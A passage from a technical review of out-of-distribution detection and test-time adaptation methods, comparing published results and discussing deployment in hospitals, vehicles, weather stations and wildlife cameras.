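4. If the score is below γλ, store the input with a weight of κ. If it is above λ/γ, store it with a weight of 1.

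Because λ is negative, setting γ above 1 makes AdaODD store only inputs it classifies with fairly high confidence. The weight κ is 5 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. AdaODD scores each input before storing it, so it uses only earlier inputs and needs no mini-batch.

Zhang and colleagues explain the weight κ with a small example. Suppose k = 1, λ = −1, and an OOD input lies at (2, 2). The nearest training point is at (1, 1), so the score is −1.41 and the detector rejects the input. Now suppose the memory also contains an earlier OOD input at (2.5, 2.5), which is only 0.71 away. With a weight of 1, the score would rise to −0.71 and the detector would accept the new input because it resembles a known outlier. With a weight of 5, the score is −3.54, so the detector rejects the input.

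On CIFAR-10, AdaODD misclassified 7.2% of OOD images as ID on average, compared with 30.8% for the same nearest-neighbour detector without adaptation. On ImageNet, the figures were 16.0% and 54.0%. The gain was much smaller on near OOD. With CIFAR-10 as ID, CIFAR-100 as OOD and a better-trained feature space, adaptation reduced the share only from 38.8% to 34.7%.

In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold on ID images beforehand and the stream contained only OOD images, so AdaODD could not store an ID image as OOD by mistake. The results barely changed when they mixed CIFAR-10 test images into the stream. AdaODD misclassified 2.3% of house-number images as ID instead of 2.2%, and 15.0% of texture images instead of 15.8%. But the stream still included whole OOD datasets, so this experiment doesn't test a stream where OOD inputs are rare.

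Adaptation also made AdaODD reject more ID images. After adaptation, the ImageNet detector accepted 93.1% of them instead of 95%. A threshold reset to accept 95% of ID images would let through more OOD images than the reported 16.0%.

The results depend heavily on γ. These are the averages for ImageNet:

| γ | OOD images accepted | ID images accepted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16.0% | 93.1% |
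| 1.1 | 30.2% | 94.4% |
| 1.2 | 37.8% | 94.7% |
| Never store OOD inputs | 54.3% | 95.0% |

A user who raises γ to 1.2 to avoid storing ID images by mistake gives up more than half of the gain.

Retraining the network after each detected OOD image worked less well than storing features. Retraining lowered the nearest-neighbour detector's average from 25.7% to 20.8% on four OOD datasets, but took 25 milliseconds per image instead of 5. For the energy score, it raised the average from 36.8% to 38.9%, and the figure for one collection of scenes rose from 10% to 50%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to noisy updates, since each update relies on a single image.

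### Memories for vision-language models

Vision-language models place images and text in the same feature space, so a detector can compare a photograph with words. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a very large number of "negative labels", words from text databases that do not name any of the known classes. A photograph is suspicious if it matches these words better than it matches the class names. The list doesn't change during testing, so the detector is inductive.

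Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* that a fixed list covers the possible OOD inputs only sparsely. Their method, CoEvo, keeps one cache of negative words and another of image features. It uses test images to guide the search for new words and to gradually refine the stored features, and it combines evidence from both caches in the final score.

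On ImageNet, CoEvo improved AUROC by 1.33% and cut FPR95 by 46% compared with strong negative-label detectors. The 46% is presumably a relative reduction, because a fall of 46 percentage points would be hard to reconcile with such a small gain in AUROC. AdaNeg (Yabin Zhang and Lei Zhang, 2024) and *ANTS* (2025) also adapt their negative examples to the test data.

*OODD* stores the features of likely OOD inputs in a priority queue, a list that keeps the strongest candidates. It treats a new input as more likely to be OOD if the input's features closely resemble several of those stored. It measures this with the K-th largest cosine similarity between the input and the stored features, so a single chance match has little effect.

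The queue can start empty. In most cases this makes little difference to the overall results, but it can make the earliest scores very unstable. A user could instead fill the queue with known outliers. If these come from the same distribution as the test OOD data, the detector has labelled examples that a deployed system usually lacks.

### Errors that reinforce themselves

A detector that learns from its own decisions can turn one mistake into many. If it stores an ordinary X-ray as OOD, it will score similar X-rays as more likely to be OOD, and it may store those too.

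Zhang and colleagues showed how badly this can go with a score based on the likelihood ratio, which is the best possible score when both densities are known. The score compares an input's distance from stored ID features with its distance from stored OOD features. They first gave the detector true OOD images, equal to 10% of the test set, and then had it collect its own examples from the inputs it found suspicious:

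| Source of the OOD examples | OOD images accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| True OOD images | 0.9% | 0.998 |
| The detector's own decisions | 99.8% | 0.02 |

An AUROC of 0.02 means the detector ranked almost every OOD image as more familiar than almost every ID image, whereas random mistakes would have moved the AUROC towards 0.5. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the empty memory at the start and the ID images that the detector stored as OOD. AdaODD is less prone to this failure because it starts from the training features, and when it has stored no OOD inputs it works like an ordinary nearest-neighbour detector.

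RTL avoids this kind of feedback because it always fits the base detector's scores, not its own corrected scores. The base detector's mistakes can still distort the fit, but they don't compound as the stream continues.

### Why confident predictions can hide new classes

Many systems must also cope with changed conditions. A car's camera should still recognise pedestrians in snow while rejecting objects it was never trained on. Researchers call this problem open-set test-time adaptation.

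Most test-time adaptation methods were designed only to handle changes in how inputs look, such as snow in an image. A common one, TENT, processes a mini-batch and then adjusts the scale and shift in the network's normalization layers to reduce the entropy of its predictions, which makes them more confident. Like the few-shot classifiers that lost their ability to detect OOD images, TENT assumes that every input belongs to a known class.

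Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, explain how this harms detection. Leaving out a constant, a network's raw output for class k is

‖wₖ‖ · ‖a‖ · cos θₖ,

where a is the image's feature vector, wₖ is the weight vector for the class, and θₖ is the angle between them. TENT keeps wₖ fixed. The network can become more confident by turning a towards the right class, but it can also simply make a longer. Zhao and colleagues found that it mostly does the latter, and that the features of all inputs grow, even when the training uses only images that a detector has judged to be ID.

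The length of a is useful for detection because OOD images usually have shorter feature vectors. Suppose there are three classes with weight vectors of length 1, and that an ID and an OOD image both have a cosine of 0.5 with one class and 0.2 with the other two:

| | Feature length, ID | Feature length, OOD | Top probability, ID | Top probability, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 10 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
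| After adaptation | 20 | 20 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

The network predicts the same class for each image as before, but its confidence no longer separates them.

### Training ID and OOD inputs differently

An obvious remedy is to make the network more confident on ID images and less confident on OOD ones. UniEnt (Gao, Zhang and Liu, 2024) divides each mini-batch into likely ID and likely OOD images, then lowers the entropy of the network's predictions on the first group and raises it on the second.

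The division contains many errors. Zhao and colleagues tested simple scores on CIFAR-10-C, which consists of CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur or weather effects. Even with the best possible threshold, which they found using the labels, only 76% of images ended up in the right group, and only 67% did on a corrupted version of ImageNet. Updating the network on the misplaced images moves it in the wrong direction.

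Zhao and colleagues' method, ROSETTA, still divides the mini-batch and makes predictions on likely ID images more confident, but it replaces the entropy increase with two other terms:

- For likely ID images, it reduces the angle between the features and the average features of the predicted class. This raises confidence without making the features longer.
- For likely OOD images, it reduces the sum of the absolute feature values, which lowers the network's outputs for every class.

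The table compares these methods on the most severe corruptions, with equally corrupted house numbers as OOD:

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10-C | AUROC, CIFAR-10-C | FPR95, CIFAR-10-C | AUROC, CIFAR-100-C | FPR95, CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 81.7% | 0.78 | 79% | 0.61 | 95% |
| New normalization statistics only | 84.2% | 0.80 | 77% | 0.72 | 84% |
| TENT | 79.4% | 0.65 | 96% | 0.65 | 95% |
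| TENT with UniEnt | 84.3% | 0.92 | 37% | 0.89 | 51% |
| TENT with ROSETTA | 84.3% | 0.94 | 30% | 0.92 | 37% |

TENT did worse on every measure than recalculating the normalization statistics from the test images, so pushing the network towards confident predictions hurt performance. ROSETTA updates the network after each mini-batch, but these methods also normalize each image with statistics from its mini-batch, so even a prediction made before the update depends on the other images in the mini-batch.

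ROSETTA reduces the conflict between classification and detection but does not remove it. On CIFAR-10-C, adding the penalty on likely OOD images raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.94 and lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 84.3%. Compared with the unadapted network, ROSETTA raised accuracy on the corrupted ImageNet images from 28% to 48%, but it raised the AUROC only from 0.50 to 0.57 and left FPR95 at about 95%.

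### Using a frozen copy of the network

Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, tried to improve the division itself. Their method, UAPA, uses a frozen copy of the original network to measure how closely each image's features match the known classes, and combines this with a measure of the adapting network's uncertainty. It then lowers entropy for likely ID images and raises it for likely OOD ones. It also pulls ID features towards the average for their predicted class and pushes OOD features away from all classes.

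The frozen copy limits feedback because training on wrongly grouped images can't change its part of the score. Without the frozen copy, UAPA's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell from 84.5% to 78.5%, below that of the unadapted network, and its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.85.

Hu and colleagues recorded the predictions for each mini-batch before updating the network on it. The full version of UAPA had an FPR95 of 13.6% on CIFAR-10-C and 27.6% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 79.5% and 95.0% for the unadapted network.

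Hu and colleagues also ran ROSETTA and got much worse results than Zhao and colleagues. Its FPR95 on CIFAR-10-C was 66% instead of 30%, while UniEnt's was 37% in both papers. Hu and colleagues used mini-batches of 100 rather than 200, and other settings may have differed too. ROSETTA's advantage over UniEnt therefore may not hold under other settings.

All of these methods did much worse on near OOD. Hu and colleagues divided the CIFAR classes so that 80% were ID and 20% were OOD:

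| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 66.8% | 0.47 | 94% |
| New normalization statistics only | 72.7% | 0.62 | 91% |
| TENT | 73.7% | 0.61 | 95% |
| UniEnt | 73.7% | 0.62 | 87% |
| ROSETTA | 71.8% | 0.61 | 93% |
| UAPA | 74.5% | 0.64 | 88% |

Most of the gain in AUROC came from recalculating the normalization statistics, which requires no training. The large differences between methods in the earlier table apply to house numbers, which look very different from the in-distribution photographs.

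### Better classification without better detection

Open-set adaptation can also appear to improve detection when most of the gain is in classification. Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026) report detection and classification separately in *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation*. Their method, ReNC, compares each image with a prototype for each class. It chooses the threshold that best divides the mini-batch's similarity scores into two compact groups, trains on the images in the more familiar group, and updates the prototypes. It makes its predictions after this update.

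The unadapted network in their comparison rejects images in a similar way but does no training. These are the results with CIFAR-10-C as ID:

| OOD images | ID accepted and labelled correctly, unadapted | ID accepted and labelled correctly, ReNC | OOD rejected, unadapted | OOD rejected, ReNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 63.6% | 82.2% | 91.1% | 98.1% |
| House numbers | 63.5% | 77.0% | 90.9% | 91.5% |
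| Tiny-ImageNet | 61.1% | 70.8% | 77.5% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 61.3% | 70.3% | 76.6% | 75.1% |

ReNC handled ID images much better in every case, but it rejected a substantially larger share of OOD images only when they were handwritten digits. With CIFAR-100-C as ID, the share of ID images accepted and labelled correctly rose from 26% for the unadapted network to 41% for ReNC, but the share of house numbers rejected fell from 92% to 78%. The threshold also changes, so a lower rejection rate does not necessarily mean that ReNC ranks images less well.

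### The order of the inputs

The order of a stream can improve or worsen detection. In one of the AdaODD experiments, house numbers came first, followed by two collections of scenes and then textures. AdaODD accepted 3.8% of the textures as ID, compared with 15.8% when textures came alone, so OOD images of one kind apparently helped it detect another. Some of the improvement could have come from the growing memory making AdaODD reject more images of every kind, including ID ones. The comparison can't rule this out because it doesn't include the share of ID images accepted.

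Lin and colleagues ran a similar test with CIFAR-10-C as ID and five kinds of OOD image in turn, starting with random noise. They measured performance with the harmonic mean of the two rates in the previous table. The unadapted network averaged 73.6%, and ReNC reached 82.3%. Eight of the nine other adaptation methods did worse than the unadapted network, including TENT at 67.8% and UniEnt at 65.7%.

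Errors building up over the long stream probably don't explain this result, because TENT's average was also 67.8% when it was restarted for each kind of OOD image. Most of the damage came from the random noise, which made up half of each stream and distorted the normalization statistics. Recalculating those statistics, without training the model to be more confident, cut the share of ID images accepted and labelled correctly from 69% to 39%.

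A stream sorted by class is also difficult. Hu and colleagues tested a vision transformer on corrupted Tiny-ImageNet images, first with mixed mini-batches and then with only one class in each:

| Method | Accuracy, mixed classes | Accuracy, one class at a time | AUROC, one class at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 22.1% | 22.1% | 0.48 |
| TENT | 26.5% | 14.9% | 0.48 |
| UAPA | 28.5% | 23.3% | 0.53 |

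This network's normalization layers process each image separately, so TENT's performance fell because of its training, not because of distorted statistics. UAPA remained slightly better than the unadapted network, but its FPR95 was about 95%.

The order of the inputs can also help to classify them. Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues (2026), in *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation*, keep a table of how often each class follows another, and multiply the network's probabilities by those from the table. Suppose that a network uses motion-sensor data to recognise activities, and gives walking and running a probability of 0.5 each. If the wearer was just sitting, and walking follows sitting three times as often as running does, the probability of walking becomes 0.75. The method builds its table from the network's original predictions, so its corrections can't reinforce themselves, and it returns to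 those predictions when the order seems uninformative.

This raised classification accuracy by up to 6.35% on streams of known classes. An OOD detector could similarly use the order of inputs if unfamiliar ones tend to arrive together, as they might in an outbreak.

### Rare OOD inputs and long runs without any

Hu and colleagues varied the OOD share of each mini-batch from 10% to 90%. UAPA had the best combined score for classification and detection at every share, and its performance was stable up to 70%. Lin and colleagues tested shares from 17% to 50% and found that ReNC's results were also stable.

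Even the lowest of these shares is high for many uses. If one input in 1,000 is OOD, about nine in ten mini-batches of 100 contain no OOD inputs. None of the experiments on RTL, AdaODD, ROSETTA, UAPA or ReNC includes a long run of only ID inputs, but the way some of these methods work suggests what could go wrong during one.

AdaODD's threshold rejects about 5% of ID inputs. With γ = 1, the setting for ImageNet, it would store about 500 of the first 10,000 ID inputs as OOD, even if no rejection led to another. Each of these errors would make it more likely to reject nearby inputs, although the correctly accepted inputs it also stores would partly offset this. ReNC always divides a mini-batch into two groups, so it would reject some images even from a mini-batch that contains only ID images. RTL would not reinforce its own errors, but it would learn β from ID images alone and would have to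 extrapolate when the first OOD image arrived.

One safeguard is to undo the adaptation regularly. When Kim and colleagues ran TENT for comparison, they restored the original network every 100 inputs to stop errors from accumulating. In an OOD detector, the same reset would also erase what the detector had learned about a rare new class, which might appear only once in several hundred inputs.

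## Evidence from deployment: when a batch is available

In a benchmark, the batch exists before the experiment begins. In practice, someone has to collect it, and five questions help to judge whether that is realistic:

- How soon does someone need an answer? A transductive detector gives none until the batch is complete.
- How many inputs accumulate by then? A small batch may contain too few OOD inputs to learn from.
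- Do OOD inputs of the same kind recur? A batch adds little if every unfamiliar input is unique.
- Does the next batch resemble the last? A semi-supervised detector depends on this, and any batch-trained detector can mistake a change in the ID data for OOD inputs.
- Who can choose the inputs? Someone who controls part of the batch can influence what the detector learns.

### A hospital, a car and a network of rain gauges

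Țifrea and colleagues designed ERD, their ensemble method, with a short-staffed hospital in mind. A classifier diagnoses each X-ray as soon as it arrives, and every weekend a separate detector searches that week's images for new diseases. The following week, doctors examine and label the flagged images while the detector looks for similar cases among new patients. The doctors' labels then go into the training data for both the classifier and the detector.

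This plan fits most of the criteria. Diagnosis is urgent, but the search for new diseases can wait a week. A contagious disease produces several similar cases, and patients have little reason to tamper with their X-rays. The plan's weakness is the number of cases it needs. Doust needed Nπ² to be about 20, which in a week with 1,000 X-rays means about 140 patients with the new disease. The plan is also only a proposal. Țifrea and colleagues tested ERD on benchmark images, and they say it suits neither real-time detection nor very rare outliers.

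COVID-19 gives some idea of when a new disease might reach such numbers. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance* followed a diagnostic tool at 12 US hospitals, using X-rays of patients not already known to have the disease. In six days of November 2020, 139 of 683 X-rays came from patients who turned out to have COVID-19, which gives an Nπ² of 28. In eleven weeks from January 2021, 258 of 5,335 did, which gives an Nπ² of 12, although the later data included only X-rays that triggered the tool's alert. A weekly batch might therefore have been large enough in November if the disease had been unknown. But the pandemic was many months old by then, and a detector would have been most valuable earlier, when there were far fewer cases.

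A car needs an inductive detector because it can't wait for a batch. At 100 km/h it covers about 28 metres a second, so it would travel more than 80 metres while a detector waited three seconds for a mini-batch of camera images. The manufacturer could still search stored recordings from many cars for objects that repeatedly cause trouble.

Rain gauges are the opposite case, because a single reading may contain almost no evidence of a fault. A gauge blocked by dust reports zero, which is also the most common correct reading. In *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, Tematelewo (2024) studied this problem for TAHMO, a network of automated weather stations in sub-Saharan Africa. The methods compared in that work check each gauge's daily rainfall against that of other gauges, so a gauge looks more likely to be faulty the longer it stays dry while its neighbours record rain.

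The tests used real rainfall records from Kenya and Oklahoma, with simulated blockages in 5% of the gauges. For each method, the table gives the lowest share of alarms that were false when the method missed at most 5% of the blockages. TAHMO was already using the mixture model. Kernel regression predicts each gauge's rainfall from a weighted average of the rainfall at the other gauges.

| Average delay | Mixture model, Oklahoma | Kernel regression, Oklahoma | Mixture model, Kenya | Kernel regression, Kenya |
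|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 15% | 50% | – | 78% |
| 30 days | 0% | 3% | 15% | 45% |
| 60 days | 0% | 0% | 15% | 15% |
| 90 days | 0% | 0% | 7% | 15% |

Waiting longer made the alarms much more reliable. False alarms are expensive because a technician has to travel to the station. TAHMO's existing check against satellite data takes about 90 days, so even a month's delay would be an improvement.

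However, faults that occur together can be harder to find. If a dust storm blocks several neighbouring gauges, their zeros match and so seem correct. In Kenya, no method kept the share of false alarms at or below 20% when three or four neighbouring gauges at the edge of the network failed together. Recurring faults help a detector that compares the batch with separate ID data, but they can cause errors in one that uses the rest of the batch to define what is normal.

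### Wildlife cameras and the next batch

Wildlife cameras also collect many images that nobody needs to classify immediately. *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data* (2026) describes a North Carolina project that gathered 2.2 million wildlife images from 4,295 camera placements between 2016 and 2019. More than half of the images showed white-tailed deer.

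A detector could learn less from these images than from the same number of independent ones. When an animal triggers a camera, the camera takes five photographs about a second apart, then starts again if the animal is still there. After cleaning, the subset used for analysis had 104,464 images in 17,471 sequences, or about six images per sequence. Sixty images of an unfamiliar species could therefore come from ten visits, or from one animal that stayed for a minute. The estimates of required batch size assume independent inputs, so the number of sequences is a better measure of batch size here than the number of images.

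A detector trained on one month's images may also be out of date by the next. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured such change in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, using images from 546 cameras that had each run for at least six months. They divided each camera's images into intervals of about 30 days, fine-tuned a species classifier on all the labelled images so far, and tested it on the next interval.

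On 20 of the cameras, the original classifier had an average accuracy of 75.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average to 53.2%, and accuracy fell on all 20. Jeon and colleagues attribute the drop to the very small number of training images for some species and to changes in both the animals and the backgrounds between intervals. Updating fewer of the network's weights and giving rare species more influence raised the average to 82.2%.

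These classifiers learned from labels and did not have to detect unknown species, so their figures don't apply directly to OOD detection. But a semi-supervised detector would face the same changes without labels to correct it. A transductive detector wouldn't have to predict next month's images, but it could still flag fresh snow as OOD if its training images came from summer.

### What hospitals monitor

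Hospitals already examine batches of inputs, but usually to check whether a system is still working. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 image-analysis algorithms that together run over 10,000 times a week. Automated alerts report technical failures daily. Each week, staff compare scanner settings and patient demographics with those in the development data, and each algorithm has a yearly review.

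The busiest algorithm, which measures body composition, runs about 8,200 times a week, while the median algorithm runs 59 times. If 1% of inputs were OOD, Doust would need about 200,000 inputs. The busiest algorithm would take almost six months to process that many, and the median one about 65 years.

The yearly reviews show how a batch can reveal a pattern that is hard to see in individual cases. One algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often failed to produce any result. Staff investigated each failure as it was reported, but each seemed unique. When they pooled a year's cases, they found that most failures came from a new type of scanner, and then that the cause was very large images and thin slices. The clinic no longer runs the algorithm on such scans. This rule is inductive because it applies to each scan separately, but staff needed a batch to discover it. They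 also knew which scans had failed, which made the task easier than finding OOD images without labels.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system to test whether unlabelled images could have revealed the arrival of COVID-19. Their test compared 500 recent images with 500 older ones, using both image features and a classifier's predictions. It detected the start and end of the first wave after a delay, while the classifier's AUROC barely changed.

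The test did not identify which patients had the disease. It may not have responded mainly to COVID-19 either, because fewer people with other conditions were coming to hospital at the same time. Smaller changes required more data. In a separate experiment, Kore and colleagues replaced part of the recent sample with X-rays of men. With 4,000 images in each sample, the test detected the change once they had replaced 40%, but with 500 it did not detect it at any percentage.

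An alarm of this kind also does not show that anything is wrong. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, changed the internal features of two chest X-ray classifiers in ways that left every output the same. A monitor that compared features raised an alarm in all six tests, while one that compared outputs raised none. When they altered the images, for example by blurring or rotating them, the alarm rate was 97% for the feature monitor and 52% for the output monitor. Monitoring only the outputs would avoid some needless alarms, but it could miss a new disease that the classifier confuses with a familiar one.

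*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes that only a few recent reports describe monitoring systems in operation. None of the studies described here compares an inductive detector with a batch-trained one on the same inputs from a deployed system, so the studies show that batches exist and can be useful, but not how much using them would improve OOD detection.

### Answering at once and reviewing later

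A user can combine the two settings. An inductive detector can score each input on arrival, and a batch-trained detector can later search the stored inputs for anything the first detector missed. For instance, the hospital could add an inductive detector to its weekday diagnosis system and use ERD at the weekend. A patient with a new disease might still go home with the wrong diagnosis, but the hospital could call the patient back.

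Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, built a simpler combination in a project led by the US Food and Drug Administration. They measure how far each image's features are from the average features of the training data. If the distance is more than three standard deviations from its usual value, they flag the image. They also average the distances for each day and keep a running total,

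Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ₀ − k),

where xᵢ is the average for day i, μ₀ is its normal value, and k is usually half a standard deviation. An alarm sounds when the total exceeds a limit, usually four standard deviations. A similar total tracks decreases.

For example, suppose the daily average normally varies with a standard deviation of 1, and a new kind of image raises it by 1. A typical day would still be well within three standard deviations of normal, but the total would grow by about 0.5 a day and reach the limit of 4 after about eight days.

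The individual detector caught 98% of images that were not chest X-rays and 85% of children's X-rays when the training data came from adults. In simulated streams, the running total detected the change to other kinds of image immediately and the change to children's X-rays within a day. Both kinds of image differ from the training data much more than a new disease differs from a known one, so detection could take much longer in the hospital scenario.

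The running total shows when a stream has changed, but not which images are responsible. A hospital could use it to decide when to run a batch-trained detector, which would rank the individual images. This would save the computation of retraining in weeks when nothing seems to have changed. However, a rare disease could be present for a long time before it moved the daily average enough to trigger the detector.

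### Estimating a detector's accuracy without labels

A user also needs to know whether the detector is working, but labels may arrive too late to help. According to *Validation is not enough*, labels for one widely used sepsis-prediction system typically take days to weeks to arrive. Labels for a new disease may take longer.

Zhang, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection*, estimate a detector's performance from its scores on an unlabelled batch. If the scores form two well-separated groups, the detector is probably distinguishing ID from OOD inputs. The best version of their method has four steps:

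1. Fit a bell curve to the detector's scores on held-out ID images.
2. Put test images in the ID group if their scores are likely under this curve, and in the OOD group otherwise.
3. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores in each group, and combine them into Gscore = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)².
4. Convert Gscore into a predicted AUROC or FPR95 with a straight-line fit to other datasets whose labels are known.

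Suppose the ID group has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If the OOD group has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15, Gscore is 0.17. If the OOD mean is 0.8 instead, Gscore falls to 0.02, which predicts much worse detection.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the line on 150 OOD datasets and tested it on 50 others, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. Across four inductive detectors, the typical error was 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points for FPR95 and about four for AUROC. An earlier method, which compares the features of the test images with those of the training images, had errors of 12.7 and 5.9 points. With medical images as the ID data, the average predicted FPR95 was 97.0%, close to the true value of 95.6%, so the predictions could also be used to identify a useless detector.

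The method worked with as few as 50 images when half were OOD. Gscore correlated strongly with performance when OOD images made up between about 9% and 91% of the test set, but less strongly outside that range, so rare OOD inputs are a problem here too. If a batch contained no OOD images, the method would still put the most unusual ID images in the OOD group and predict an AUROC, even though there would be nothing to detect.

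Zhang and colleagues did not test detectors that had trained on the batch. Such a detector's scores might form two clear groups for the wrong reason, for example because half the images came from a new scanner. Gscore would then indicate good performance even if the detector had missed every case of a new disease.

### Monitoring a classifier as it adapts

Test-time adaptation makes this problem harder because the model keeps changing. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents an alarm for such models that needs no labels from the test stream. It sounds when a classifier's average error since deployment is clearly higher than its original error plus a tolerance, such as five percentage points.

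The alarm uses the classifier's uncertainty, which is 1 minus its highest class probability, as a substitute for the missing labels. A threshold divides inputs into certain and uncertain ones. For classification errors, the main result is that

average error ≥ share of test inputs that are uncertain − share of original inputs that were uncertain but correctly classified.

For example, if 40% of test inputs are uncertain, and 8% of the original inputs were uncertain but correctly classified, the average error is at least 32%. If the original error was 20% and the tolerance is five points, the alarm should sound once there is enough data to rule out chance.

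This calculation assumes that the share of uncertain but correct predictions does not grow by more than the share of confident errors. Adaptation also changes a classifier's overall uncertainty, so Schirmer and colleagues reset the threshold after each update, using 1,000 labelled inputs from the original distribution.

The alarm was set to have at most a 20% chance of ever sounding falsely, provided the assumption holds. On strongly corrupted ImageNet photographs, it sounded within 25 updates for all four adaptation methods tested. It stayed silent on uncorrupted photographs, and on satellite images where the error rose but remained within the tolerance. It also worked when TENT was deliberately made to adapt so fast that the classifier ended up giving every image the same label.

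The alarm failed under severe changes for methods that adapt only the network's last layer, because their uncertainty no longer separated correct predictions from errors. It worked better when uncertainty was replaced with the distance to the nearest class prototype. A user might not know that this replacement was needed, since checking whether uncertainty still separates correct predictions from errors requires labels.

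A long period of good performance can also delay the alarm. If the error is 20% for 1,000 updates and then jumps to 50%, the average takes another 200 updates to reach 25%. The alarm is even less suited to finding rare OOD inputs. If 1% of patients have a new disease and the classifier misdiagnoses them all, its average error rises by at most one percentage point. If the classifier is confident about those patients, the estimated error may not rise at all.

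### When someone can choose the inputs

Most of the experiments assume that nobody is trying to mislead the detector. This is reasonable for rain gauges and most X-rays, but less so for logged conversations with a language model, because users write the inputs and some have a reason to avoid detection. A company reviewing these logs may still have millions of inputs and time to examine them, and a successful method of misuse is likely to recur.

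People who supply part of a batch can corrupt what a detector learns from it. They could submit many strange but harmless inputs to take up reviewers' time. They could also add ordinary inputs, which would make the rare OOD ones harder to learn from. If a detector updates itself on inputs it has accepted, they could gradually train it to accept unusual ones. An inductive detector is also vulnerable, because someone who finds an input it accepts can reuse it indefinitely.

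A batch can help against this kind of repetition, as it did against the near-copies of mislabelled letters in the handwriting experiment by Goldwasser and colleagues. But those copies targeted the letter classifier, not the batch training, so the experiment does not measure how well the detector would resist a corrupted batch.

Other safeguards limit only some of the damage. AdaDetect still limits the share of wrong flags when an attacker chooses the OOD inputs, provided that the ID inputs match the calibration data, but the attacker can reduce the number of detections. A frozen copy of the network, like the one in UAPA, gives the detector a reference that the stream can't change, but Hu and colleagues tested it only on ordinary streams. Schirmer and colleagues' alarm could miss inputs chosen to make the classifier confidently wrong.

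### Computation, privacy and revalidation

Computation is rarely the main obstacle to a weekly review, since ERD and Doust can both train in less than an hour. Such training times would be impractical if a detector had to retrain for every mini-batch in a stream.

Privacy may matter more, because a batch-trained detector has to keep inputs until the review, while an inductive one can delete each input after scoring it. This is a smaller change for a hospital that already archives its X-rays than for a company that would otherwise delete its users' conversations. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that unlabelled test data are not always available, and give unannotated medical images from a new hospital as a case where they are. Some streaming methods store only features or running totals, which reduces the amount of personal data kept, but the features may still reveal something about the people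 they came from.

A changing detector also makes decisions harder to reproduce. If the same X-ray gets different scores in March and April, a doctor may want to know why. With ERD, the hospital could save each week's networks and use them to rescore the image. With a method that normalizes each image using the rest of its batch, the hospital would have to save the batch too, and with a streaming method it might also need the order the images arrived in.

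Each retrained detector is a new model, so earlier test results may no longer apply to it. Before the Mayo Clinic releases an algorithm widely, it runs a limited trial in which radiologists check the results during their normal work. Repeating such a trial every week would be impractical. A hospital could instead leave its diagnostic classifier unchanged and use the retrained detector only to choose images for doctors to review. A bad update would then waste their time or miss cases, but it would not directly change a diagnosis.

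The hospital could also test each new version of the detector automatically. With 1,000 recent ID images that the detector did not train on, it could estimate a false positive rate of 5% with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Testing whether the detector finds new diseases is harder, because no labelled examples exist. The hospital could remove a known disease from the training data, add some cases of it to a copy of the batch, and check whether a detector trained on that copy finds them. Success would show that the procedure can work with that number of cases, but a real new disease might look more like the familiar ones.
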